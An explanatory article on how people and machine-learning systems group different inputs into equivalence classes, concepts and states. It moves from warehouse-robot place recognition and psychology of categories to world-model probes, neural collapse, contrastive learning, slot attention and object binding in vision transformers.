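# How learning systems group inputs into concepts and states, and how consistent their world models are

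## What it means to treat different inputs as the same

Categorisation is the grouping of different things for some purpose. People do it with words and with their senses. Machine-learning systems, which learn their behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote, do it with numbers. Both need it because the same input rarely occurs twice. A system can apply what it has learned to a new input only if it treats that input as another instance of something it has already met, so the usefulness of its learning depends heavily on which differences it ignores.

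A way of grouping inputs can only be right or wrong for a particular purpose. For example, a warehouse robot that carries parcels and steers by camera gets a different image when a lamp fails, when it rolls forward half a metre, or when a tall parcel on its tray blocks part of the view. It should almost always ignore the change in lighting. Moving half a metre doesn't affect which aisle the robot is in, but it matters a lot for whether the robot is about to hit a shelf. The parcel is clutter when the robot is working out where it is, but it is the only relevant part of the image when the robot is working out where to go.

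*Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (2025) describes a real example, a wheeled robot arm that scans library shelves. Traditional methods for building a map and locating the robot in it fail among the book aisles because the geometry repeats, so the robot fits planes to the shelves on either side and keeps to the middle. It can treat every aisle as the same when steering this way, but it has to tell them apart to find a particular book.

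### Equivalence classes, and how any function makes them

Mathematics has an exact notion of "the same for some purpose". A relation ~ on a set is an equivalence relation if it is

- reflexive: x ~ x for every x;
- symmetric: if x ~ y, then y ~ x;
- transitive: if x ~ y and y ~ z, then x ~ z.

The equivalence class of x is the set of everything equivalent to x. These classes form a partition, meaning that together they cover the whole set and no two distinct classes overlap. If some z belonged to both the class of x and the class of y, then x ~ z and z ~ y, so x ~ y by transitivity, and the two classes would be the same.

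LibreTexts' *Equivalence Relations* gives the standard example of whole numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by n. With n = 4, the numbers 1, 5 and 9 are in one class. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides *Relations* add an example from programming, where "set x to 1, then add 1" and "set x to 2" are different pieces of code with the same effect. In both examples, two inputs a and b are equivalent when f(a) = f(b) for a chosen function f. Any function that gives an output for every input defines an equivalence relation this way, because equality is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Every fixed rule from inputs to outputs therefore groups its inputs, even if nobody intended it to. If the warehouse robot's controller answers each image with left, right, straight on or stop, it sorts every image its camera could produce into at most four classes.

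Most learning systems work in stages. A neural network, for example, is a function built from layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple curve or threshold. Training adjusts the weights slightly, over and over, so that the final output fits the examples better. The numbers that the layers compute for a particular input are the network's activations. They are a representation of that input, which means a new description of it that the rest of the computation depends on.

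A network f can be split at any layer into an earlier part f₁ and a later part f₂, so that f(x) = f₂(f₁(x)). If f₁ gives the same activations for two images, f₂ receives the same input for both and must return the same output. Later layers therefore cannot separate the two images again. They can still merge images that f₁ kept distinct.

Sometimes the designer wants a merge. If t is the change that dims the lamp, and f₁(t(x)) = f₁(x) for every image x, then the representation is invariant to dimming. Invariance is always relative to a given change, and a representation invariant to every change would be constant and therefore useless.

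### Wrong merges and wrong splits

A grouping can be wrong in two ways. A wrong merge treats two inputs as the same when they differ in a way that matters. If aisle 7 and aisle 12 hold identical racks and the robot treats their images as one place, it delivers the parcel to the wrong aisle. A wrong split treats two inputs as different when they are the same in every way that matters. If the robot treats aisle 7 by day and aisle 7 at night as two places, it can't use its daytime route after dark and has to learn the aisle again.

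Roboticists have long had names for the sources of both errors. Kuipers and Beeson (2002), in *Bootstrap learning for place recognition*, call them perceptual aliasing, where different places look the same, and image variability, where one place looks different on different occasions. The survey *Visual Place Recognition* stresses that a system must match very different pictures of one place while rejecting similar pictures of two different places. Reducing one problem tends to make the other worse. Kuipers and Beeson's robot first groups similar images into clusters, which removes the variability but often increases the aliasing. It separates the places that the clustering merged only in a second step, when it builds a map of how the places connect.

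The harm from wrongly treating two inputs as the same depends on what the system is for. *Wearable camera-based human absolute localization in large warehouses* (2020) concerns people who walk among mobile robots. A robot must stop when a person comes within a set distance, so the system has to track the person's location. The racks are identical, and the resulting "strong visual aliasing" would cause errors in any method that matches image features against a map of the whole building. Mistaking one aisle for another could place the worker one aisle over and fail to stop the robot next to her.

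Extra sensors do not always help either. *ShelfAware* (2025) presents a system that works out its position in a shop from what is on the shelves. In a working grocery store of 3,500 square feet, it found its position from scratch in 62% of trials, better than every method it was compared with. When the experimenters supplied perfect object recognition, the figure rose to 98%, and under those conditions adding depth readings made performance worse. Depth readings capture shape, which differs little from one run of shelving to the next.

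### Categories in people

*A Study of Thinking*, by Bruner, Goodnow and Austin (1956), is a classic source in psychology for the idea that thinking depends on treating different things as equivalent. They begin by noting that people can tell apart some 7 million colours but get by with about a dozen common colour names. Anyone who responded to every difference they could detect would be overwhelmed, so people categorise, which means "to render discriminably different things equivalent".

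Bruner and his co-authors also use the term "equivalence class", and they define it by behaviour. A person has one when he responds to a set of things he can tell apart as the same kind of thing. An air-raid siren, a piton that comes loose on a climb and a dressing-down from a superior may all set off the same bodily reaction, from which an observer infers a class of danger situations, even if the person could not put it into words. This is the function recipe again, with the response as the output. Bruner and his co-authors distinguish equivalence categories, which group different things of one kind, such as two strangers, from identity categories, which group different forms of one thing, such as the crescent moon and the full moon. The warehouse robot needs both, because it must recognise aisle 7 by day and by night as the same aisle, and aisles 7 and 12 as two members of the class of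 aisles.

Their boldest claim is that people invent categories rather than discover them. People could group objects by a nearly infinite number of properties, so similarity limits the possible groupings but doesn't determine which one a person will use. The test of an invented category is whether it helps with prediction. Eleanor Rosch, the psychologist who did most to change the field in the 1970s, gave the world a larger role in shaping categories. In *Principles of Categorization*, she argued that categories give the most information for the least effort when they match the perceived structure of the world as closely as possible.

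Rosch is better known for disputing that categories have clear boundaries. On the older view, which goes back to Aristotle, a category is defined by a list of features, and anything that has them all is a full and equal member. In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, Rosch (1975) took ten everyday categories, such as fruit, bird and furniture, listed 50 to 60 members of each, and had 209 students rate on a seven-point scale how well each member fitted their idea of the category. The students agreed closely. When she split them at random into two halves, the halves' average ratings correlated at .97 or higher. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) proposed that some members are better examples because they share more attributes with other members of their category and fewer with members of other categories.

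Such ratings do not by themselves show that membership comes in degrees. People also rate some triangles as better triangles than others, even though every triangle has exactly three sides. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students for yes-or-no judgments of membership on 540 pairs, such as "apple, fruit", in two separate sessions. The students agreed that chairs are furniture and that cucumbers are not. They disagreed with one another about bookends, and often with their own answers from the earlier session. This is harder to reconcile with the old view, because a person whose answer changes between sessions is not applying one fixed function.

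Even if people judge membership in a category by degree, a shopper looking for furniture still has to choose which department to go to. Rosch herself describes categorising as treating a thing, for the purpose at hand, as equivalent to the other members of the category and different from non-members. A concept is then a summary that covers all the members of a class, which is roughly the definition in Smith and Medin (1981), and the graded judgements are about how closely a thing matches that summary.

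### Why being similar is weaker than being equivalent

Similarity can fail to be transitive, so grouping similar things together does not guarantee equivalence. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, adapts an example from William James: Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are geographically close, and Cuba is similar to Russia because their politics (in 1977) are similar, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Transitivity fails here because the basis of comparison changes from geography to politics.

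Tversky's own account represents each object as a set of features. Where A and B are the feature sets of objects a and b, the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A),

where f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights that are zero or more. Shared features raise similarity; features that only one of the two has lower it. Give Jamaica the single feature "Caribbean", Russia the single feature "communist", and Cuba both. Let f count features, with θ = 1 and α = β = ½. Jamaica and Cuba then score ½, Cuba and Russia also score ½, and Jamaica and Russia score −1. If α and β differ, symmetry can go as well, and Tversky reports that people judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea.

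Transitivity also fails when a system measures similarity as an ordinary distance. Suppose three pictures of an aisle have brightness 0, 6 and 12, and a system treats two pictures as the same when their brightness differs by no more than 10. The first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first does not match the third because their brightness differs by 12.

This matters for neural networks because their activations are long lists of finely graded numbers, and two different photographs will hardly ever produce exactly the same list. Requiring exact equality would therefore merge almost none of them. Treating lists as the same when they are close enough would merge many, but closeness in this sense is not an equivalence relation, so it does not produce clean classes. Getting classes requires drawing boundaries, for instance by assigning each image to the nearest of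 a few stored examples, with a fixed rule for ties. This assignment is again a function, so it gives a partition, but it separates images that are very close together if they fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

### One image, two states

So far the robot has looked at one picture at a time. A picture is an observation, the data that the sensors deliver at a given moment. A state is the set of facts about the situation that determine what can happen next, such as where the robot is, which way it faces and what it carries. The camera turns states into observations and, like any other function, groups together the states that produce the same output. If aisles 7 and 12 look exactly alike from the entrance, both states produce the same image, and no network can tell from that image alone which aisle it shows. The robot can use memory to tell them apart, since if it turned left at the loading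 dock twenty seconds ago, it is in aisle 7.

The usual formal setting for such problems is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for what happens. "Markov" means that the current state and action determine those probabilities, so earlier history adds no information. Bisimulation, the strictest common criterion for which states a planner can safely merge, merges two states only if every action gives them equal rewards and equal probabilities of reaching each group of merged states. A robot that has only observations may also need its history, because its current image may leave out information that earlier observations contained.

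According to *Scaling Local Control to Large-Scale Topological Navigation* (2019), the traditional remedy for ambiguous views is to keep a belief over states, which is a probability for each place the robot might be. The paper's system uses a simpler method, matching a short sequence of remembered views instead of a single view. This can still fail where nothing distinctive is in sight, and the robot may then loop through the same views without making progress. The system therefore counts how often the robot has visited each view and, when it starts to loop, steers its next choice elsewhere.

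An August 2026 experiment in *Topometric Autonomous Vehicle Localization by Combining Visual Embeddings and Feed-Forward 3D Models* compares image matching with and without memory. It uses two recordings of the same route, both made in cloudy weather but with the window blinds in different positions. On one stretch, the map held a nearby image, but none of the nine best matches from the whole map came from the right place. The blinds had made the right place look unfamiliar and other places look right. There, a method that matched each image afresh repeatedly put the vehicle in the wrong region of the map, while a method that carried its accumulated belief forward stayed close to the true position. The researchers chose this stretch because single-image matching fails there, so the result shows how memory helps but not how often it is needed.

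### World models, and how to look for one

Language models face the same problem with text instead of pictures. Most are transformers, neural networks that process sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer keeps a list of activations for each token, and every layer updates each list with information from other positions in the sequence, so earlier text can serve as memory. Developers train these models mainly by next-token prediction. The network receives the beginning of a text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, and training adjusts its weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The training data doesn't label the situation that the text describes. A network that tracks this situation anyway has a world model, meaning whatever in a system tracks the state of its surroundings and how that state changes.

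Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn the part about tracking the state into something one can test, and leave the effects of actions for later work. Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world W is a real living room. A camera α turns it into images, and the first layers f₁ turn those into activations. The candidate world model M is the robot's place on a simple floor plan. The activations contain M if there is a simple function g that reads the floor plan off them correctly, so that for every state w of the room

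φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))),

where φ is the map from the real room to the floor plan. Both φ and g have to be simple, since with no such limit one could "find" almost anything. When g is linear, a weighted sum of activations, it is a linear probe. Researchers train a probe on inputs for which they know the right answer and then check whether it reads new inputs correctly.

A successful probe may still tell us little about the network. The property might have been just as easy to read from the raw input, in which case the network did not have to learn it. Li and colleagues point out that counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of some facts about geography. The property might also be part of the output the task requires, or it might be present in the activations but not used by the rest of the network.

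Researchers can test that last possibility with an intervention, in which they change the activations and see whether the output changes as they predicted. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons followed the sentiment of the text. The network wrote negative reviews when the researchers fixed that neuron at zero, and positive ones when they fixed it at one. The neuron affects the output but does not determine the next character, so it is a very partial model of the world.

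These tests all examine the inside of a network. Other researchers judge a world model by the system's behaviour, checking whether its answers are consistent with one another. A system can meet one standard without meeting the other. Li and colleagues note that a lookup table of move sequences could predict every position in noughts and crosses perfectly, but they would not say that it has a model of the game. They also guess that the world models in general-purpose systems will be local, holding for some kinds of input and explaining nothing about the rest.

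## How training turns raw inputs into objects and categories

A network with random weights already groups its inputs, as every function does, but the groups aren't useful. Training reshapes them by lowering a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output on an example is from what the designer wanted. Groups form because training pushes the network to keep two inputs apart only when separating them lowers the loss. Some losses are even lower when the network treats both inputs the same.

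Which inputs a network groups together therefore depends on the loss and on what the designer supplies with the inputs, which may be lists of properties, labels, pairs of altered images, or nothing.

### Broad distinctions before fine ones

The clearest account of how groups form concerns a network too simple for practical use. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a network that receives a code for an item, such as a canary, and predicts the item's properties. It has two layers of weights and none of the usual curves or thresholds, so its prediction is

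ŷ = W₂W₁x,

where x is the code and W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and the true properties. A single matrix could compute everything that these two can, since their product is itself a matrix. The two-layer network learns in a different order, though, and the order is what produces the groups.

The running example has a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. In a slightly fuller version, each item has one property that all four share, one that it shares only with the other item in its branch (animals or plants), and one of its own.

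| | grows | moves | has roots | flies | swims | has bark | has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits such a table into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern over the items with a pattern over the properties, and its singular value s measures how much of the table it accounts for. Here the values are easy to find by hand. An item has three properties in common with itself, two with the other member of its branch and one with each item in the other branch. Adding up these counts with the signs of each pattern gives s²:

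- all four alike (+, +, +, +): 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7, so s = √7 ≈ 2.65;
- animals against plants (+, +, −, −): 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3, so s = √3 ≈ 1.73;
- canary against salmon (+, −, 0, 0): 3 − 2 = 1, so s = 1;
- oak against rose (0, 0, +, −): 3 − 2 = 1, so s = 1.

Suppose the weights start near zero and the codes for different items are uncorrelated. Saxe and colleagues show that the network then learns each mode separately, along an S-shaped curve. A mode that starts at strength ε comes within ε of its full strength s after a time

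t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε),

where τ is a constant that grows as the learning rate shrinks. Strong modes finish first. If ε is one millionth, the mode common to all four items takes 5.6τ, animals against plants takes 8.3τ, and the two species modes take 13.8τ. This happens because each layer's weights grow in proportion to the other layer's, so growth compounds, and it compounds faster for a larger s. With a single layer of weights nothing compounds. The time is then τ ln(s/ε), and all four modes finish between 13.8τ and 14.8τ.

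For a while, the two-layer network can tell an animal from a plant but can hardly tell a canary from a salmon. At 5.5τ it has learned 99% of the animal-plant mode but only 6% of the canary-salmon mode, and its hidden activations for the two animals are still close together. As a result, it wrongly gives the salmon some of the canary's ability to fly. The mode common to all four items adds ¼ to the prediction that a salmon flies, the animal-plant mode adds another ¼, and the canary-salmon mode eventually subtracts ½. At 5.5τ the network's value for "flies" is 0.53 for the canary and 0.47 for the salmon. The canary's value later rises to 1, and the salmon's falls to 0. Saxe and colleagues found the same temporary rise in a wrong prediction in their own version, and compare it to children's belief that worms have bones, which experience can't have taught them. They prove that a single-layer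 network never goes through such a phase.

If the hidden layer has at least four units, the trained network discards nothing. With two units, it could learn only the two strongest modes and would never distinguish the canary from the salmon.

Real data are noisier than this table, and some categories are too faint to learn. Saxe and colleagues consider a category of Kₒ objects and K_f features among Nₒ objects and N_f features in total. A feature of the category turns up with probability p in its members, and everything else turns up with probability q. What matters is the category's coherence,

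C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] · KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f).

If C is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn the category at all. Even small categories can exceed this threshold. Among 1,000 objects and 1,600 features, a category of 40 objects and 40 features has a C of (40 × 40)/√(1,000 × 1,600) ≈ 1.26 when the first factor is only 1.

The theory doesn't explain how a network comes to treat two different photographs as pictures of a canary, because its input already identifies the item. This step is the hardest one for a system that works from camera images. Saxe and colleagues show that a more complex, nonlinear network, trained earlier on animals and plants, separated its items in the same order, but that network also received named items rather than images.

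### Labels, and what they throw away

An image classifier takes a photograph as input and outputs a probability for each class. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 0.01 when p is 0.99, and it never quite reaches zero. Further training can therefore still lower the loss after the network classifies every training image correctly, and developers often keep training.

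Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured what happens in this last stretch. The activations h in the final layer before the output settle into a very simple pattern, which they named neural collapse. Write μ_c for the average of h over the training images of class c, and μ for the average over all of them. The pattern has four parts:

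- NC1: the variation within each class shrinks to nothing, so every training image of class c ends up at μ_c.
- NC2: the class averages, measured from μ, become equally long, and the cosine of the angle between any two approaches −1/(C − 1), which is as far apart as C equal vectors can all be.
- NC3: the output weights for class c come to point in the same direction as μ_c − μ.
- NC4: the network ends up choosing whichever class average is nearest to h.

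With three classes, the class averages form an equilateral triangle, and with four, a tetrahedron. NC4 is the nearest-example rule for sorting finely graded activations into distinct classes, but here the network learns this rule without anyone programming it in.

NC1 removes the differences between members of a class, such as a dog's breed or the direction it faces, and NC2 removes the relations between classes. A cat is more similar to a dog than to a lorry, but at full collapse all three classes are equally far apart, so the final layer no longer contains the tree that Saxe's network recovered.

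The evidence for the pattern is broad. Papyan and Han trained 480 networks, covering three designs and seven datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They kept the best learning rate for each of the 21 combinations of design and dataset, and the measures of collapse kept falling long after the training error had reached zero. The evidence that collapse also makes networks better is weaker. Accuracy on new images rose during this last stretch in 18 of the 21 combinations, but fell from 65.0% to 62.4% for one of the ImageNet networks. The median change across all 21 was a gain of 0.35 percentage points.

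Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, point out that all this concerns training images. They tracked the ratio of variation within classes to variation between classes on both training images and new ones. In many settings the ratio fell close to zero on the training images, but it didn't on the new images in any of them. This makes sense, because if every new image landed exactly on the average of its correct class, one could get a perfect classifier from a network trained on only ten examples. A trained classifier therefore merges new images only roughly, though it merges its training images almost completely.

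It may be better if a network doesn't completely merge inputs that share a label. Hui and colleagues imagine training a network to label ten kinds of image only as "animals" or "objects" until even new images collapse onto two points. This merging suits the two-label task, but anyone who later tries to recover the ten original classes from those activations can get at most 20% accuracy, because each point holds five classes with nothing left to separate them. They also ran real experiments with less extreme collapse. They trained networks to distinguish odd digits from even ones, and animals from vehicles, saved snapshots during training, and then retrained each snapshot on the finer classes. Snapshots with more collapse did worse, but they had also trained longer on the coarse labels, so the experiment doesn't show that collapse itself did the damage.

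Later work has found several conditions under which the pattern fails. Papyan and colleagues used equal numbers of images in each class. *Unpacking Softmax* (2025) reports that when some classes are rare enough, their averages can merge into a single point, even though the labels separate them. It also notes that collapse is less likely when training uses heavily altered copies of the images.

Whether collapse appears also depends on the training algorithm. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, ran more than 3,900 training runs on small image datasets. Collapse appeared with plain gradient descent and with Adam, a popular algorithm that rescales each weight's step according to its recent gradients. It did not appear with AdamW, a variant that developers commonly use for large transformers. Zhao and colleagues traced the difference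 to weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step. The original Adam adds this pull to the gradient before rescaling, while AdamW applies it directly to the weights. They also prove, for a simplified relative of AdamW, that one necessary condition for collapse never holds.

A network trained with AdamW still discards most of what distinguishes two images of the same class. In the main comparison, the variation within classes fell by 97.2% from its starting value under AdamW, compared with 99.5% under Adam. AdamW mostly failed to produce the exact symmetry, in particular the match between output weights and class averages.

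Too much weight decay can also prevent neural collapse. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026), a small network trained on handwritten digits never met the criterion for collapse at a decay of 0.0005 or higher. Papyan and colleagues used 0.0005 on six of their datasets, so the limit must depend on the network and the training recipe. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* also reports no valid collapse with 100 classes, which it attributes to its training procedure.

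### Pairs of views

Labels are expensive, and whoever writes them fixes in advance what counts as the same. Contrastive learning replaces them with pairs. The designer takes a photograph and makes two altered copies of it, or augmentations, for example by cropping different regions, mirroring the image or shifting its colours. Training then pushes the network to give these two copies similar activations and to give copies of other photographs different ones. The usual loss is InfoNCE. For a copy with activations z it is

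L = −log [ exp(sim(z, z⁺)/T) / Σₖ exp(sim(z, zₖ)/T) ],

where z⁺ belongs to the copy's partner, the sum runs over the partner and the copies of other photographs, sim is the cosine of the angle between two lists of activations, and T is a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near from far. This is cross-entropy again, for the task of picking the partner out of N candidates. A network that gave every image the same activations would score log N, or about 5.5 with 256 candidates, so the loss doesn't reward ignoring everything.

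A designer who chooses an augmentation t declares that x and t(x) are equivalent, and the loss pushes the network towards invariance to t. Two crops of one photograph usually share their colours, so a network could match them by colour alone and learn little about shape. Colour jitter, which randomly shifts the colours of each copy, prevents this by making colour a poor guide to which copies belong together. If the jitter is strong enough, the network may stop representing colour altogether. That does no harm if the goal is to tell cars from boats, but a warehouse robot that has to separate parcels with red hazard labels from parcels with green ones would wrongly group them together. Mirroring can likewise make a network group arrows that point left with arrows that point right.

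Equivalence also spreads beyond the pairs the designer intended. Suppose one crop of a cow photograph and one crop of a sheep photograph both show only grass. The cow is then equivalent to the grass and the grass to the sheep, so by transitivity the cow and the sheep belong to the same class. The InfoNCE loss only partly enforces this, because it pushes the two photographs apart while pulling each towards its own patch of grass. The resulting compromise is another reason why the network's groups have no sharp boundaries.

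Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved the claim in the title of their paper, *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021), for an ideal case. They assume that a smooth, invertible function generates each image from a set of hidden factors. The content factors are the same in both copies of an image, while each style factor changes in at least some of the pairs. The network has unlimited data and outputs exactly as many numbers as there are content factors. If it makes the outputs for paired copies agree perfectly while otherwise spreading its outputs as evenly as possible, it keeps all of the content and none of the style. Its numbers need not match the content factors one by one, but an invertible function connects the two sets. The proof also allows content to influence style, as when the kind of animal affects the likely background.

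These are strong assumptions. When one object hides another, different scenes can give the same image, so invertibility fails. Nobody knows how many content factors a photograph has, either. More importantly, "content" here means whatever the augmentations leave unchanged. If the designer jitters the colours, colour is style by definition, and the theorem provides no way to judge whether that was a good choice.

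Meta's DINO family is a leading line of self-supervised vision models, which learn from images without labels, in 2025 and 2026. DINO still trains on paired views of the same image but doesn't need to compare each image with others. A "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher" network that sees a different view, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights. DINOv3, published in August 2025, reports strong results on tasks that need a prediction for every part of an image.

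CLIP pairs each image with its caption instead of with another view of the same image, so its training does little to preserve details that captions leave out. Masked autoencoders (MAE) hide most of an image and train the network to fill in the missing pixels. This loss does not require the network to represent two different images the same way.

### From patches to objects

Labels and paired views apply to whole images, but most images contain several things. To pick up a parcel, a robot has to distinguish the parts of its camera image that show the parcel from those that show the shelf behind it. Psychologists call this grouping of features into objects "binding".

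Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, built binding into the network. Their module holds a small number of vectors called slots, which compete to account for parts of the image. *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (2025) sets out the main steps:

1. An ordinary vision network turns the image into a list of features for each location n. Learned matrices turn each list into a key kₙ and a value vₙ.
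2. Each slot s starts from a random vector, and another learned matrix turns it into a query q_s.
3. The score of slot s at location n is kₙ·q_s/√D, where D is the length of the vectors.
4. At each location the module turns the scores into shares that add up to 1 across the slots: A(n, s) = exp(score of s) / Σ exp(score of each slot).
5. Each slot takes an average of the values vₙ, weighted by its shares, and updates itself with the result. Steps 2 to 5 then repeat for a few rounds, with the updated slots in place of the random ones.

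Step 4 makes the slots compete. If one slot scores 2 at a location and its only rival scores 0, they get 88% and 12% of that location, so one slot's share can grow only if another's shrinks. Once a slot has taken most of a red ball, its query moves closer to the ball's features, so it takes more of the ball in the next round. Any slot can end up with any object.

In the version without labels, a decoder turns each slot back into part of a picture and adds the parts together, and the loss is the difference between the result and the original image. The slots are small, so the loss is lower when each one covers a region that can be described in few numbers. Those regions are the objects in computer-generated scenes of plain shapes, but often not in photographs. A patch of blue sky is easy to rebuild from one slot, while a person in a striped shirt and dark trousers may be easier to rebuild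 from two. The module also has no information about how many slots an image needs. With too few, it has to merge objects, and with too many it tends to split them. Seitzer and colleagues made progress on real photographs in 2022 by having the slots rebuild the activations of a DINO network instead of the pixels, so part of the grouping came from DINO.

Perhaps, then, a large network does the binding without help. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, looked for it in vision transformers, which cut an image into a grid of patches and treat each patch as a token. They trained a probe to decide from the activations x and y of two patches whether both patches lie on the same object. Its output is

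σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In effect the probe reduces each patch to a short vector and then compares the two vectors. Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always choosing "different" is right 72.6% of the time. Among networks of the same size, the best layer of each gave these results:

| Network | What its training rewards | Accuracy of the probe |
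|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | agreement between views of one image | 90.2% |
| Classifier | the correct label | 84.2% |
| CLIP | matching an image to its caption | 82.9% |
| MAE | filling in hidden pixels | 76.3% |
| None (always "different") | | 72.6% |

DINOv2 makes almost two-thirds fewer errors than a baseline that always gives the same answer, and MAE makes about an eighth fewer. The networks have similar designs, which suggests the training matters more than the architecture. Li, Salehi and colleagues think the difference comes from DINO's paired views, because the same objects usually appear in both, but they say they haven't tested how each kind of training produces binding.

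The probe might have succeeded just by recognising classes, since two patches of dog usually belong to the same dog. The researchers checked this with probes that first assign each patch to a class and then compare the classes, and these did worse. They also made a test picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. Through DINOv2's middle layers the probe got better at telling the cars apart, but in later layers it grouped all the red cars as one object. This suggests that the network separates individual objects partway through and then merges them by class, although one picture is weak evidence. Information about where each patch lies fades over the same layers.

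Li, Salehi and colleagues also tested whether the network uses this signal. They took the part of the activations that the probe depends on, shuffled it among the patches of an image, and trained new output layers to outline the objects. The score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2, and DINO's own training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. Some of the damage could come from giving the later layers unusual combinations of activations. When the researchers instead gave every patch the average signal of its true object, the outlining score rose from 35.1 to 37.0. The score for labelling each region by class rose slightly when they applied this change at half strength, but fell below its starting point at full strength. The network therefore probably uses the signal, although the researchers do not claim that binding causes better performance on such tasks.

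A single accuracy figure can hide a lot here, because two random patches of one object are usually close together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, a preprint by an independent researcher, measured how the probe's answer changes with the distance d between two patches of the same object. The probability of "same" follows

P(d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c.

In DINOv3, the probe's score for two patches of the same object is 0.74 when they are less than three patches apart and, on the largest objects, drops to 0.50 for the most distant pairs. On a second set of photographs, it fell from 0.69 to 0.44, with λ about 5.5 patches. Singal trained the probe on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, so a score of 0.44 means the probe slightly favours the wrong answer. The decline appeared with three kinds of probe, and in CLIP as well as DINO. Its size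 varied considerably between probes, and Singal warns against reading much into any particular value of λ.

Belonging to the same object is an equivalence relation, so if patch A belongs with B and B belongs with C, then A belongs with C. The relation the probe reads from these networks doesn't always follow this rule and behaves more like similarity. The probe can link each patch of a long bus to its neighbour but fail to link the front to the back. It wrongly splits large objects more often than small ones. It correctly linked 97.5% of pairs on objects of two to four patches, but only 61.6% on objects of more than 64.

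Wrong merges are also common. Singal found that the probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at recognising that two patches belonged to different objects when the objects were of the same class than when they were of different classes. The gap remained after Singal matched the pairs for distance and object size. Simply comparing the activations for similarity gave a gap about half as large, so the probe's gap reflects more than the similar appearance of objects in the same class. The probe did no worse on objects that partly hid one another once Singal allowed for their size.

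Large vision transformers bind patches into objects without being designed to, but they do it best for small objects that stand apart from others of their kind. They do poorly on a shelf of identical parcels, for example. The networks contain information about which patches belong together, but a simple probe can read it out only after training on examples of objects, which in this case were human outlines.

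### Concepts in a module of their own

In all of these networks, what the system has learned about a category is stored among millions of weights. *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CATS Net, which instead represents each concept as a list of 20 numbers. Researchers can extract this list, compare it with others and pass it to another network.

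CATS Net has two modules. The task-solving module receives 2,048 features that a standard network has extracted from an image, and outputs yes or no. The concept-abstraction module receives a concept vector and turns it into gates, numbers between 0 and 1, for each layer of the task-solving module. Each gate multiplies one activation. If four activations are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the gates for "apple" are 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0.5, the next layer receives 0.9, 0.2, 0 and 2. The system checks an image for an apple when it receives the "apple" vector, and checks the same image for a table when it receives the "table" vector.

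A collapsed classifier has lost the difference between two breeds of dog for every later use, whereas a gate near zero removes a feature only for the current question. The feature is available again for the next concept vector. Each vector sorts all images into two classes, so two images can be in the same class under one vector and in different classes under another.

Each training example pairs an image with the vector for a category, and the right output is yes if the image belongs to that category and no otherwise. Half of the examples are matches. The vectors start out random. Training alternates between adjusting the weights of both modules with the vectors fixed and adjusting the vectors with the weights fixed.

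Guo and colleagues trained 30 copies of CATS Net to judge whether an image belongs to a given category, using the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. Accuracy on new images ranged from 86% to 100% depending on the category, against 50% for guessing. This yes-or-no test is easier than those scores suggest. A system that wrongly accepted 5% of mismatched pairs would say yes to about 50 wrong categories if asked about all 1,000 for a single photograph. The network that supplies the 2,048 features had also already learned from ImageNet's labels, so CATS Net compresses categories that people had defined rather than discovering them in raw images.

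Learning the vectors helped more when the modules had fewer layers. With three layers in each module, learned vectors beat fixed random ones by only about two percentage points, because the modules could adapt to almost any vectors. With a single layer, the modules lost this ability, and accuracy with fixed random vectors fell from 94.4% to 79.3%. Learned vectors raised it to 95.4%.

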